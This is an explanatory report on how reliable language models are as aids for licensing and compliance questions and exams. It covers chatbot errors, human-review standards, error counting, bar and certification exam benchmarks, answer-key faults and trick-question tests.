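# Language models as decision aids in licensing and compliance exams: how reliable they must be and when a person must check

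## What these systems decide and how their errors are counted

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People ask them whether a food cart needs a permit or whether a landlord may turn a tenant away, and some governments and firms have set up their own chatbots to answer similar questions. The models are also being applied to the exams people take to enter regulated occupations. In most of these settings the system is a decision aid, which means that a person considers its output and then decides. That person can catch the system's mistakes, whereas an automated decision takes effect without anyone reviewing it first.

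A licensing exam, such as the bar exam for lawyers, is a test that a person must pass to practise a regulated occupation. The California State Auditor (2026), in *The February 2025 Bar Exam*, describes such exams as a way to tell candidates who are at least minimally competent from those who are not and could harm the public. CLEAR's *Licensure Examinations*, a guide for licensing boards, treats this as the sole purpose and rules out using the exam to pick the best candidates. The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) likewise ties credentialing to a minimum level of competence that protects the public. A marking error therefore matters only if it moves a candidate across the pass mark, because it then licenses an unsafe practitioner or excludes a safe one.

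The term "compliance exam" is looser than "licensing exam". It covers tests and structured sets of questions that people or firms answer to show that they know or meet the rules that apply to them. Examples include the yearly quiz on money laundering that bank staff take and a regulator's questionnaire for a firm.

### Four uses, and who bears the errors

Answering questions about licences and rules is the best-documented use, largely because of a chatbot that New York City launched in autumn 2023 to help business owners check its rules. Reporters at The Markup and THE CITY, two non-profit newsrooms, tested it in 2024. Their results are too old to measure current technology, but the errors are still good examples. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the chatbot wrongly answered that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash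 (which a 2020 city law forbids) and that landlords could reject tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. A business owner who relies on such an answer may be held responsible for the breach, but the first people harmed are the workers, customers and tenants, who never saw the answer. The city added a warning against using the responses as legal advice, and by 4 February 2026 it had taken the chatbot down.

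Wrong answers can also deter people from doing what the law allows. The Open Data Institute, a British research body, put more than 22,000 prompts about UK public services to several models and compared the responses with official sources. Computer Weekly reported in *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* that many responses were correct, but the models rarely indicated when they lacked an answer. One model wrongly ruled out Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people raising an orphaned child, for anyone who received other benefits for the child. A carer who believed this would not claim, and the household would lose the money. The models Computer Weekly names were mostly small or older, so the test is weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

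Employees can ask a chatbot whether their own firm's conduct complies. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation*, a legal commentary, gives hypothetical examples in which the chatbot wrongly says that a contract needs no legal review or that an incident needs no escalation. The employee relies on the answer, and so, without knowing it, does every manager who would otherwise have heard of the incident. Such an error leaves very little trace because nobody opens a file. It harms whoever the incident affected, and later the firm if a regulator finds out. Firms have little reason to publish real examples.

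A model can also write exam questions, as a contractor's AI did for part of California's February 2025 bar exam. The output is then a question and its entry in the answer key, the list of answers the exam counts as correct. The examining body relies on both, and candidates have to. If the key is wrong, candidates who know the law lose the mark, and those who make the same mistake as the key gain it. A bad exam question affects everyone who takes the exam, unlike a chatbot's bad answer, which reaches one person at a time.

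Marking is the use whose output is closest to the decision itself. The examining body relies on the mark, and so do the future clients of those who pass. Those clients are exposed to incompetent practitioners if marking is too generous, while harsh marking denies licences to competent candidates who have spent months and a good deal of money preparing. The best-known precedent involved a statistical model, not a language model. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used a "standardisation model" in setting school grades. Computer Weekly quoted a spokesperson for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, as saying that Ofqual maintained this was not automated decision-making because teachers and exam board officers took part in the decisions. All four uses raise the question of how much a person must do before a decision counts as theirs.

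### When an aid becomes the decision

In *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment*, the ICO has since drawn a general distinction between decision-support, where the system only supports a human decision-maker, and automated decision-making (ADM), where the system decides "without meaningful human involvement". For that involvement to be meaningful under *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO's guidance on the UK's data protection law, the reviewer must take the relevant data into account, have the authority to change the outcome, and step in before the decision reaches the person concerned. Entering the data or designing the system does not count. Spot checks are not enough either, because no human is involved in the decisions that go unchecked. This guidance dates from March 2026 and is still a draft; on 13 November, in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO listed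 its guidance on automated decisions among work to come.

By that standard, an organisation can automate a decision while sincerely believing that its software is only an aid. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about their hiring software. It concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many of them were likely relying on solely automated decisions. The law firm DLA Piper notes in *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) that most had thought their tools only supported a decision. This evidence concerns hiring rather than licensing. The employers also volunteered, so it can't show how common the problem is among employers generally, though volunteers are probably more careful than the rest.

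A tool meant to aid a decision can end up making it, even when everyone acts in good faith. Much of the reason is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence before them contradicts it. According to the second International AI Safety Report (February 2026), as cited by Computer Weekly, people follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook the signs of an error or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. Time pressure presumably contributes too.

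Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000, is an unusually detailed case, though it concerns writing rules rather than answering questions about them. For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), Steven Hsieh obtained the ChatGPT history of the city manager, Lee Spell, who had used the chatbot to write laws and policies. AI Governance Institute's summary, *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), counts 1,974 sessions between November 2023 and September 2026. Some sessions lasted as little as three minutes before the text went onto the city council's agenda. An anti-discrimination policy came from a single prompt and passed four days later with only the contact details changed.

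Spell told Hsieh that every ordinance receives human review, and that the city uses a text as written if it needs no editing. That may be true, since someone could have read the text without changing it, and the council did vote. But the council members did not know that a chatbot had drafted the text, so they had no reason to check it as a chatbot's draft. People formally made every decision, but it is impossible to tell from the record whether anyone exercised judgement over the anti-discrimination policy. An organisation that wants to call its system an aid needs records that show whether people exercised judgement.

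### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

Wrong answers often do not look wrong. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary wrote for judges in England and Wales, explains why. Public chatbots generate the words the model predicts are most likely, given the prompt and its training text, rather than drawing answers from authoritative databases. The most likely words need not be the most accurate answer. Some products add retrieval, in which software fetches documents such as statutes and gives them to the model to answer from. The model still composes the answer and can misread the documents.

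*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains models' errors by what training rewards, rather than by the fact that models produce one word at a time, which human speakers also do. Pretraining adjusts a model until the text it produces resembles the text it learned from. This works well for facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling. People's birthdays follow none, so the model learns what a birthday looks like without learning whose is whose. Kalai and colleagues prove that, leaving aside some correction terms, the rate at which a model generates errors is at least twice the rate at which the same model, used as a judge, would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. One consequence is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text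 contains no errors.

Much of licensing law consists of principles that recur in thousands of documents, so language models can probably learn them reliably. Isolated details, such as the fee in one town's ordinance or an exemption that a state board adopted last spring, tend to be harder to learn. The model's prose is equally fluent in both cases because fluency is a pattern it learns well.

The bound does not stop a model from abstaining, which in this field means giving no answer and passing the question to a person. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to tune and compare models discourage abstaining, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. On such a test, a guess with a one-in-four chance of being right earns a quarter of a point on average, while abstaining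 earns nothing. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model from late 2024, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people whose ratings shape a model in later training often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

The result can be poor calibration. A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Without that match, a confident tone is no evidence that an answer is right. Trick questions make calibration worse because their wording, options or premise make a familiar but wrong answer look right. Some contain a false premise that a correct answer has to reject. For example, a question may ask for the renewal deadline of a permit that does not exist.

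### Counting the errors

Suppose 100 shop owners each ask a chatbot whether they may do something without a further licence. The law allows it in 80 cases and forbids it in 20. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any system of this kind.

| | Law allows it (80) | Law forbids it (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System answers "allowed" | 76 correct | 6 false positives | 82 |
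| System answers "not allowed" | 4 false negatives | 14 correct | 18 |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, here 76 plus 14 out of 100, or 90%. A false positive is an answer of "allowed", "compliant" or "pass" when the truth is the opposite, as with New York's answer on tips. A false negative is an answer of "not allowed", "not compliant" or "fail" when the truth is the opposite, as with the carer's lost allowance. The 90% accuracy combines two very different error rates. The system wrongly forbids 4 of the 80 permitted acts (5%) and wrongly allows 6 of the 20 forbidden ones (30%).

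The base rate is the share of cases in which a condition is present before anyone applies a test. Here the condition is that the law forbids the act, and the base rate is 20%. A program that answered "allowed" to every question would be 80% accurate and miss every prohibition. The base rate also affects how far an owner can trust a given answer. Of the system's 82 answers of "allowed", 6 are wrong, or about 7%. Suppose the same system serves owners who ask only when they already have a doubt, so that the law forbids 60 of the 100 acts. If it still wrongly forbids 5% of lawful acts and wrongly allows 30% of forbidden ones, it gives 56 answers of "allowed", of which 18, or about a third, are wrong. An accuracy figure from one group of users may therefore not hold for another, even when the system is unchanged.

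In fraud detection and medical screening, a "positive" is usually the alarm, whereas in the table above it is a decision of "compliant". The ICO gives the example of a bank account that an automated system freezes on suspicion of fraud. If the customer is innocent, the bank's engineers will call the freeze a false positive, but in the table it is a false negative, because the system wrongly decided "not compliant". A vendor who promises "very few false positives" may therefore be promising few false alarms, without saying how many violations the system misses. It is safer to ask what the system wrongly decided than to rely on the label.

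The choice of denominator can change a figure just as much. New York City's technology office claimed that its chatbot was over 95% accurate, week after week. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the office had divided by the number of prompts it recorded as "Q&R" rather than the number of questions users asked. Dividing by questions asked gave an accuracy of between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The office had also left out answers it filed under "Room for Improvement". It rejected the auditors' recommendations and stood by its figures.

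User feedback was also counted in two ways. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions, and 70 people clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, 50 of them down. The auditors reported 71% negative feedback. The office preferred a figure of around 2.25% of all responses, which is roughly the result of counting everyone who didn't click as satisfied. Neither figure is an error rate, because people who click are probably more dissatisfied than average, and a business owner who receives a confidently worded wrong answer may well click thumbs up.

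Counting errors also assumes that the system answers a question the same way each time. When the New York City Comptroller's staff asked the chatbot about disposing of business waste, it first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer on a second try. A question about summer camps for a five-year-old succeeded or failed depending on word order, and typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the response. The auditors observed that people with learning disabilities, or with English as a second language, may get worse answers more often. Running the same 100 questions through such a system a second time may produce different counts in the table.

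## What a pass mark in an exam shows about a model

Professional exams have questions with known answers, so developers and researchers have tested language models on bar exams, medical licensing exams and exams for many smaller certificates. The score is the share of marks that one version of a model earned on one set of questions. An examining body set the pass mark for human candidates.

An exam samples a small part of what a lawyer or doctor has to know. When a person passes, the examining body assumes that they have also studied the rest, can apply it to a client's or patient's problem and will look up what they have forgotten. These abilities tend to occur together in people who went through the same training, but they may not in a language model, which can explain a difficult doctrine and then give the wrong number for the article that contains it.

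*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) raises further doubts about the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states share. The exam covers general law rather than the law of any one state, and its multiple-choice questions do not resemble the daily work of practising lawyers. People also sit the exam without books, whereas a model was trained on so much text that it is in effect taking an open-book exam.

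### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), who ran the simulation, reported in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* a score of about 297 out of 400, with an average of 4.2 out of 6 on the written parts. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* gives the model's result on the multiple-choice part as nearly 76%, and the highest pass mark in the United States as 273, in Arizona. GPT-4 therefore beat the highest pass mark by about 24 points while getting about one in four multiple-choice questions wrong.

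Martínez mainly disputed OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored in the "top 10%". The exam's administrators publish no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on a chart from the February 2019 sitting of the Illinois bar exam. But most people who sit the exam in February had failed it in July, and they score much lower than July's candidates. Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile against three other groups.

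| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| All first-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row gives the 45th percentile for the whole exam, but the paper's abstract gives about the 48th. The last two rows assume that scores follow a normal distribution. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how they had graded the essays.

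GPT-4's answers are the same in every row, and only the group of people it is compared with changes. A percentile can help someone compare a model with job applicants, but it is of little use to a client who wants to know how often the model's advice is wrong.

*Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, an observational study of the written German medical licensing exam, reports that GPT-4 answered 796 of 937 questions correctly (85%), while students averaged 76%. The pass threshold was 60%, so a candidate could pass with two in five answers wrong. GPT-3.5 scored 58% overall but still passed one of the three exams.

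### How many errors a pass allows

Newer models pass more exams, but a large recent test shows how many errors a passing model can still make. Ul Haq and Cabot (2026), in *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, gave 60 models 30 sample exams from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board, which certifies software testers. The certificate is not legally required, but the format is close to that of many licensing exams. The questions, 1,171 in total, are multiple-choice, and the pass mark is 65%. Each model received a question, its options and the number of options to choose, and had to reply with only its choice.

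Gemini 3 Flash and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 were the only two models to pass all 30 exams. Gemini 3 Flash had the best total, with 1,024 correct answers (87%), but it still got 147 questions wrong. It missed 2 of the 114 questions that only require recalling a term and 25 of the 135 that require breaking down a situation. Questions from real users are probably closer to the second kind.

Counting passes also leaves out how many questions a model answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 1,005 questions correctly, 22 more than the August version of GPT-5, but passed fewer exams. It failed the exam on testing gambling products by one mark, with 62.5%. A score can also depend heavily on the exact version of a model. On the exam about testing with generative AI, the August version of GPT-5 scored 71.7% and a later, lightly updated version scored 94.9%. The small update does not obviously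 explain the gap.

For the expert-level certificates, Ul Haq and Cabot used only the multiple-choice questions and left out the essays that human candidates must write. A model earned nothing by abstaining, as in the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise, so the score does not measure whether it would refer a question to a person when it should.

An examining body can accept a pass mark of 65% because a newly certified tester usually works alongside others and can ask them for help. A chatbot with the same score may answer thousands of people, and if it gets a rule wrong, it may repeat the error to everyone who asks about that rule.

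### The Colombian benchmark

A multiple-choice exam includes the right answer among its options, but users usually ask questions without giving any options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions with and without options, using a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with reference answers for comparing models. Members of the same group had earlier given five models 458 bar-style multiple-choice questions from Bolivia, Colombia and Puerto Rico, and the best model got 79.7% right. The new benchmark, dated 5 October 2026, has 1,042 questions on ten areas of Colombian law. Of these, 305 are multiple choice with four options, 682 ask for a short written answer and 55 present a case for longer analysis.

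Law students wrote 415 of the original questions in five workshops between November 2025 and March 2026. The project's lawyers and students working alone supplied another 669. A legal assistant checked every question for clarity, a specialist then reviewed its law, and the two decided together whether to admit it. They dropped 42 of the 1,084 and edited 93% of the rest at least once. The review was careful, but only three specialists covered the ten areas, and most areas had just one. No second expert answered the questions independently, so nobody knows how often two Colombian lawyers would have agreed on the answers.

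The 15 models range from Cohere's Command R of August 2024 to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each answered every question once, without web access or documents. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores will become outdated sooner than the pattern in them.

For multiple choice, the score is simply the share of questions on which the model picked the correct option, and blind guessing would earn about 0.25. Written answers are harder to score. Manrique and colleagues had two language models, GLM 5.2 and GPT-4.1, compare each answer with a reference answer, and averaged their ratings. Three quarters of a rating consists of a measure called F1, which counts the claims that the two texts share and those that appear in only one of them:

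F1 = shared claims ÷ (shared claims + half of all unshared claims)

The remaining quarter measures how similar the texts are in meaning. Suppose the reference answer makes four claims and the model makes six, of which three match. That leaves four unmatched claims, three from the model and one from the reference, so F1 is 3 ÷ (3 + 4 ÷ 2) = 0.6. If the similarity is 0.8, the answer scores 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.65. It may score no higher even if the model's three extra claims state the law correctly.

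Here are the results for six of the 15 models. "Relevancy" measures how directly an answer addresses the question, whether or not the answer is true.

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Correctness of written answers | Relevancy of written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.905 | 0.447 | 0.758 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.428 | 0.742 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.859 | 0.451 | 0.792 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.856 | 0.389 | 0.745 |
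| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.672 | 0.340 | 0.824 |
| Command R | 0.577 | 0.329 | 0.797 |

No model scored above 0.451 on written answers. This can't be compared directly with the 0.905 on multiple choice because the two scores use different scales, so it doesn't show that models are half as reliable when they have to write. Manrique and colleagues come close to drawing that conclusion when they suggest that a model with 0.86 on multiple choice may be correct on fewer than half of its written answers. A mean of 0.45 can come from many partly right answers as well as from a mixture of perfect and worthless ones. Of all the written answers, 39% scored below 0.3 and only 6% above 0.7, so most were middling or poor by this measure.

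Human marks give a better idea of how good the answers were. A legal expert, with two students who looked up every cited norm, marked a sample of 323 answers without knowing which model had written them. They gave an average mark of 2.85 out of 5 and considered 41.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer. GPT-5.4, marking the same kind of answer against a list of required points, rated only 8.8% useful. The automatic marker was clearly too harsh, but the human markers still judged more than half of the answers not useful. The sample contains only about 21 answers per model and mixes weak models with strong ones, so it cannot give a rate for any one model.

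The relevancy ratings are more worrying for lay users. Qwen2.5 72B had the highest relevancy of all 15 models but one of the lower correctness scores. Across 11,055 answers, the correlation between the two ratings was only 0.08, so users can learn almost nothing about whether an answer is right from whether it sounds like a direct reply to the question.

### What the models got wrong

Some of the worst results came from questions that look easy. Of the ten written questions with the lowest scores, three required the name of the judge who wrote or decided a particular ruling, four required an exact article in a 2022 law on conciliation (a form of dispute settlement), and three were about what particular rulings decided or meant. But the models did comparatively well at explaining the difference between two legal concepts. This fits the account of errors in the first section, since article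 numbers follow no pattern that a model could learn from other laws.

A lawyer would look up such details, and software with retrieval could too. The benchmark therefore measures what the models retained from training, not what a product with access to Colombian statutes could do. Manrique and colleagues left out web search to keep the comparison fair, and they name access to authoritative sources as the most promising improvement. There is also no score for lawyers answering from memory, who would presumably struggle with the same questions.

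The models' citations are a more concrete measure than the correctness score. On a subset of 350 questions, GPT-5.4 checked 5,140 references to numbered laws and other norms. It classed 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as real norms that did not support the claim, and 1.6% as invented. It classed 90.3% of its own citations as correct, but only 23.1% of those from Nvidia's Nemotron 49B. Yet Nemotron answered 69.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, which would be enough to pass many exams.

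GPT-5.4 did this checking and marked its own answers along with those of other models. The human team also checked citations and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 91% of the answers that contained them. GPT-5.4 never flagged a citation problem where the team had found none, so the disagreements must have been over bad citations that GPT-5.4 missed. The true share of bad citations may therefore be somewhat higher than GPT-5.4 counted.

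Asking several models and taking the majority answer did not help either. When models missed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro got right alone. A reviewer who treats agreement between two chatbots as confirmation risks accepting an error they share.

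### Why a good ranking can mislead

The models ranked in nearly the same order on multiple-choice and written questions, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. A rank correlation compares only the models' positions, so it would still be 0.94 if every written answer had scored half as much. A firm can therefore use a cheap multiple-choice test to discard weak models. It can't use the ranking to decide whether the remaining model may advise customers, because even the best model may be wrong too often.

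The correlation also covers models of widely differing ability, from Command R to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and weak models tend to do badly on any test. It is less informative about models of similar ability. GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 differed by about one question out of 305 on the multiple-choice test, but on written answers GPT-5.4 scored 0.451 and GLM 5.2 scored 0.389. GLM 5.2 was also one of the two judges of the written answers.

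Manrique and colleagues recommend treating multiple-choice accuracy as an upper limit on practical reliability. That seems sensible for a model working from memory, but a product with retrieval could exceed that limit, because it could look up an article number that the model alone gets wrong even in multiple choice.

### Bar essays marked by law teachers

In the writing part of the Japanese bar exam, candidates read a long account of events, find the legal issues and argue them through. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) gave three models 21 questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams. Each model answered every question once with no added material, once with sample questions and answers, and once with both the samples and the relevant statutes. Seven experts from a law faculty, one for each subject, marked all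 189 answers.

The average score was 25.6 out of 100, barely above 25, the mark below which a real candidate fails at once. The experts rated 5.3% of the answers "good", 9% "adequate" and none "excellent", which leaves about 86% rated "poor". These results are mostly out of date, since GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024 and the newest of the three models, OpenAI's o3, is from April 2025. Only one expert marked each subject, and the experts did not mark any candidates' scripts for comparison, so they may have been stricter or more lenient than real examiners.

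The comparison between the three set-ups will probably stay useful for longer than the scores. When given the statutes, Claude 3 Opus rose from 30.4 to 37.1, but o3 and GPT-4o gained only about one point each. The statutes improved the models' references more, cutting the share of false ones from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus and from 30.8% to 22.8% for o3. But the markers still criticised weak application of the law to the facts in 28% of the answers they commented on, compared with 31% with samples alone. Retrieval will probably reduce wrong article numbers, the fault that stood out in Colombia, but a model can still apply the correct article badly.

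A higher mark did not mean fewer false references, either. When they received only the questions, o3 averaged 29.8 and GPT-4o 16.2. But 236 of the 681 laws and precedents that o3 mentioned were false, compared with 12 of the 103 that GPT-4o mentioned. Across all the answers, 14.8% of the references to laws and 66.9% of those to precedents were false. Only one law graduate checked the references.

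Manrique and colleagues, however, cite a blinded study from 2026 in which sixteen US law professors preferred models' short answers to those of their peers. This suggests that the low marks in Colombia and Japan depend partly on the jurisdiction, the task and the models, although a preference does not establish that an answer is correct.

### Questions the model has already seen

Everything so far assumes that the questions are new to the model. If a question and its answer were in the training text, which researchers call contamination, the model may reproduce the answer without being able to solve a similar problem. This inflates the exam score but doesn't help users, who bring their own questions.

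The models may well have seen the software-testing exams in training, since the board publishes both questions and answers on its website. To test how much memory contributed, Ul Haq and Cabot took questions that the two models that passed every exam had already answered correctly, and reworded or rearranged them. GPT-5 got 93.6% of the altered questions right and Gemini 3 Flash 91.5%, so the models probably had not merely memorised strings of words. They could still have learned from the published solutions which answer the board prefers, because that knowledge would also help with reworded questions.

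Contamination is less of a concern for the Colombian benchmark, because its questions were written for the project rather than copied from an old exam. The Japanese questions had been public for a year or more before the newest of the tested models appeared, but the models still did badly, so exposure to a question evidently does not guarantee a good essay on it. Multiple-choice exams seem more vulnerable to contamination, since a model only has to associate each question with one option.

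### Wrong answer keys

A score is also only as reliable as the answer key. The best-studied case is MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that researchers have long used to compare models. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2025), 14 experts rechecked 100 questions from every subject and found errors in more than 9% of this sample. After adjusting for the number of questions in each subject, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. The share is above 10% in professional law and 57% in virology.

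Some of these questions have the wrong option marked as correct. Others have two correct options or none, or refer to something the reader cannot see. Many of the faults arose when software copying questions from textbooks split an option in two or lost one. A recurring problem in professional law is that questions assume US law without specifying it.

Such errors can change which model appears best. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on the full set of virology questions in the sample and first after Gema and colleagues removed the faulty ones. In professional law, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues take this as a possible sign of memorisation, since a model should not be able to work out a wrong answer key. That is plausible where the key is wrong, but where a question is faulty because it doesn't mention US law, a model could match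 the key by assuming that US law applies.

A test whose answer key is wrong on several percent of the questions can separate a good model from a bad one, but it cannot support a claim that a model is right 99% of the time. Suppose a model scores 90% on a test where that figure is 6.5%. If the model answered all of those questions correctly and was marked wrong, its real error rate would be 3.5%. If it gave the same wrong answers as the key, its real error rate would be 16.5%.

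The newer benchmarks have the same weakness, to an unknown degree. Manrique and colleagues examined the ten multiple-choice questions that models most often missed in the Colombian benchmark. One had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)", an error that reviewers had missed in all three stages of review. Two others depended on a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point that legal scholars dispute. Ul Haq and Cabot found 15 questions that all 60 models got wrong. For one of these, about a typical input device for gaming, the answer key lists a touch screen but not a joystick as correct.

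Checking the questions that every model misses is an easy way to find errors in the answer key, but it finds only errors that no model has learned. If a model has learned the same mistake, the test counts its answer as correct and nobody has a reason to look at the question again.

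## Error rates on trick questions

Trick questions help distinguish a model that makes scattered mistakes from one that fails almost every time a question departs from the usual pattern. Both can score 90% overall, because an average score does not show which questions a model gets wrong.

### What trick questions exploit

The table sorts trick questions by what they exploit. All the examples are invented.

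| What the question exploits | Example |
|---|---|
| A missing correct option | "Does my food cart need a restaurant licence, a bar licence or a hotel licence?", when it needs a street vendor's permit |
| A false premise | "How many days do I have to appeal to the licensing court?", when there is no such court |
| An inverted task | "Which of these is not a ground for suspending a licence?" |
| An irrelevant detail | A question about whether a barber's licence has expired that dwells on the prizes the barber has won |
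| A changed format | "Am I not covered if a customer falls?" instead of "Am I covered if a customer falls?" |
| A misleading authority | A question that quotes an official-looking letter with an exemption that the law does not contain |

These kinds of trick question overlap, but they require different abilities. The food cart question, for example, also has a false premise, that one of the three licences must apply. A system has to reject every option to answer that question, whereas it has to doubt a document that looks reliable to handle the letter.

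### When the right option is missing

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 questions, which became the test set. In the other 32, one of the remaining options was presumably defensible.

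Six models answered both versions of the 68 questions, with an instruction to reason step by step.

| Model | Correct, original version | Correct, changed version | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

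These figures follow the results table in the paper. The paper's text lists the same six drops but matches three of them to different models, with 33.8 points for Claude, 36.8 for Gemini and 26.5 for GPT-4o. The subtraction is correct in every row of the table, but that doesn't show whether the rows are labeled with the right models, so only the results for DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Llama are certain. The mismatch may explain why press accounts disagree.

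In the original version, a candidate only has to find the best option, but choosing "None of the other answers" means being confident that every other option is wrong. Bedi and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions because the medicine is the same. People would probably lose some marks too, though Bedi and colleagues didn't test any. The added difficulty makes a fall from 81% to 43% harder to explain than a small drop. The two models with the smallest drops, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were the only ones built to reason at length before answering.

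All six models have since been superseded. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) comes closest to repeating the test on recent models. It used 100 MedQA questions and counted how often a model answered confidently when it should not have, because either the right answer or the context was missing.

| Model | Errors on ordinary questions | Confident answers, right answer removed | Confident answers, context removed |
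|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 18% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 12% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4% | 6% | 15% |

The improvement since early 2025 looks large, but the two studies measure slightly different things, since a hesitant wrong answer may not count as a confident one. The rates also depend on who judges the answers. With only 100 questions, the 95% intervals are wide. With the answer removed, they run from 12% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 7% to 20% for GPT-5.5, so the test can't rank those two.

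Harder questions produce much higher error rates. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tested eleven models on groups of questions that shared a pool of answers, after removing some of the answers, which left some questions unanswerable. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on every benchmark, but it still answered 17% of the unanswerable questions about long reading passages, 38% of those from GPQA (a set of difficult science questions) and 54% of those from a medical set with images. Qwen models answered at least 90% of the unanswerable questions on every benchmark. In a simpler format, where models got one question at a time and were told they could reply "none", the eleven models' rates ranged from 12% to 97.5%. Many of these models are small and cheap, but a firm building a chatbot for routine enquiries may well choose one.

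When the right answer is missing, the wording of the alternative also affects how often a model rejects the wrong answers. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a study unrelated to the licensing organisation of that name, tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions. On difficult real cases from a medical journal, GPT-5.2 chose the right course of action 78.5% of the time when it was one of four options. When the right answer was replaced with "None of the Above", the model chose that option only about half the time. It chose "I don't know" in 25% of cases when that was the replacement, and "I need assistance" in 20%. When offered both "None of the Above" and "I don't know", it chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases.

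In a decision aid that is supposed to pass hard questions to a person, a button labelled "ask a colleague" may get much less use than one labelled "none of these rules applies", even when both lead to the same person. In most of these runs, the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Allowing them to reason raised the share of correct rejections on the journal cases by only 2.4 percentage points on average.

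Guo and colleagues also conclude that larger models have a wider gap between finding right answers and rejecting wrong ones. That holds within several families of open models, but the opposite pattern appears in their figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o scored 69% on the journal cases and rejected the wrong options about 30% of the time, a gap of 39 points. The gap for the newer GPT-5.2 was about 28 points. They did not examine how close each wrong option came to being right, so some apparent errors may be defensible answers like those that Bedi's clinician screened out.

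One reason models answer questions that lack necessary information is that the options contain clues. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) removed the images from medical questions that needed them. GPT-5 still chose the right option 37.7% of the time, when random guessing would give 20%. After the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its accuracy fell to 20.0%, so it had apparently been relying on how the original options related to each other. Replacing one wrong option with "Unknown" raised accuracy by about 5 to 8 points across the models. They seem to have eliminated "Unknown" as a wrong option, although it was the only answer justified without the image.

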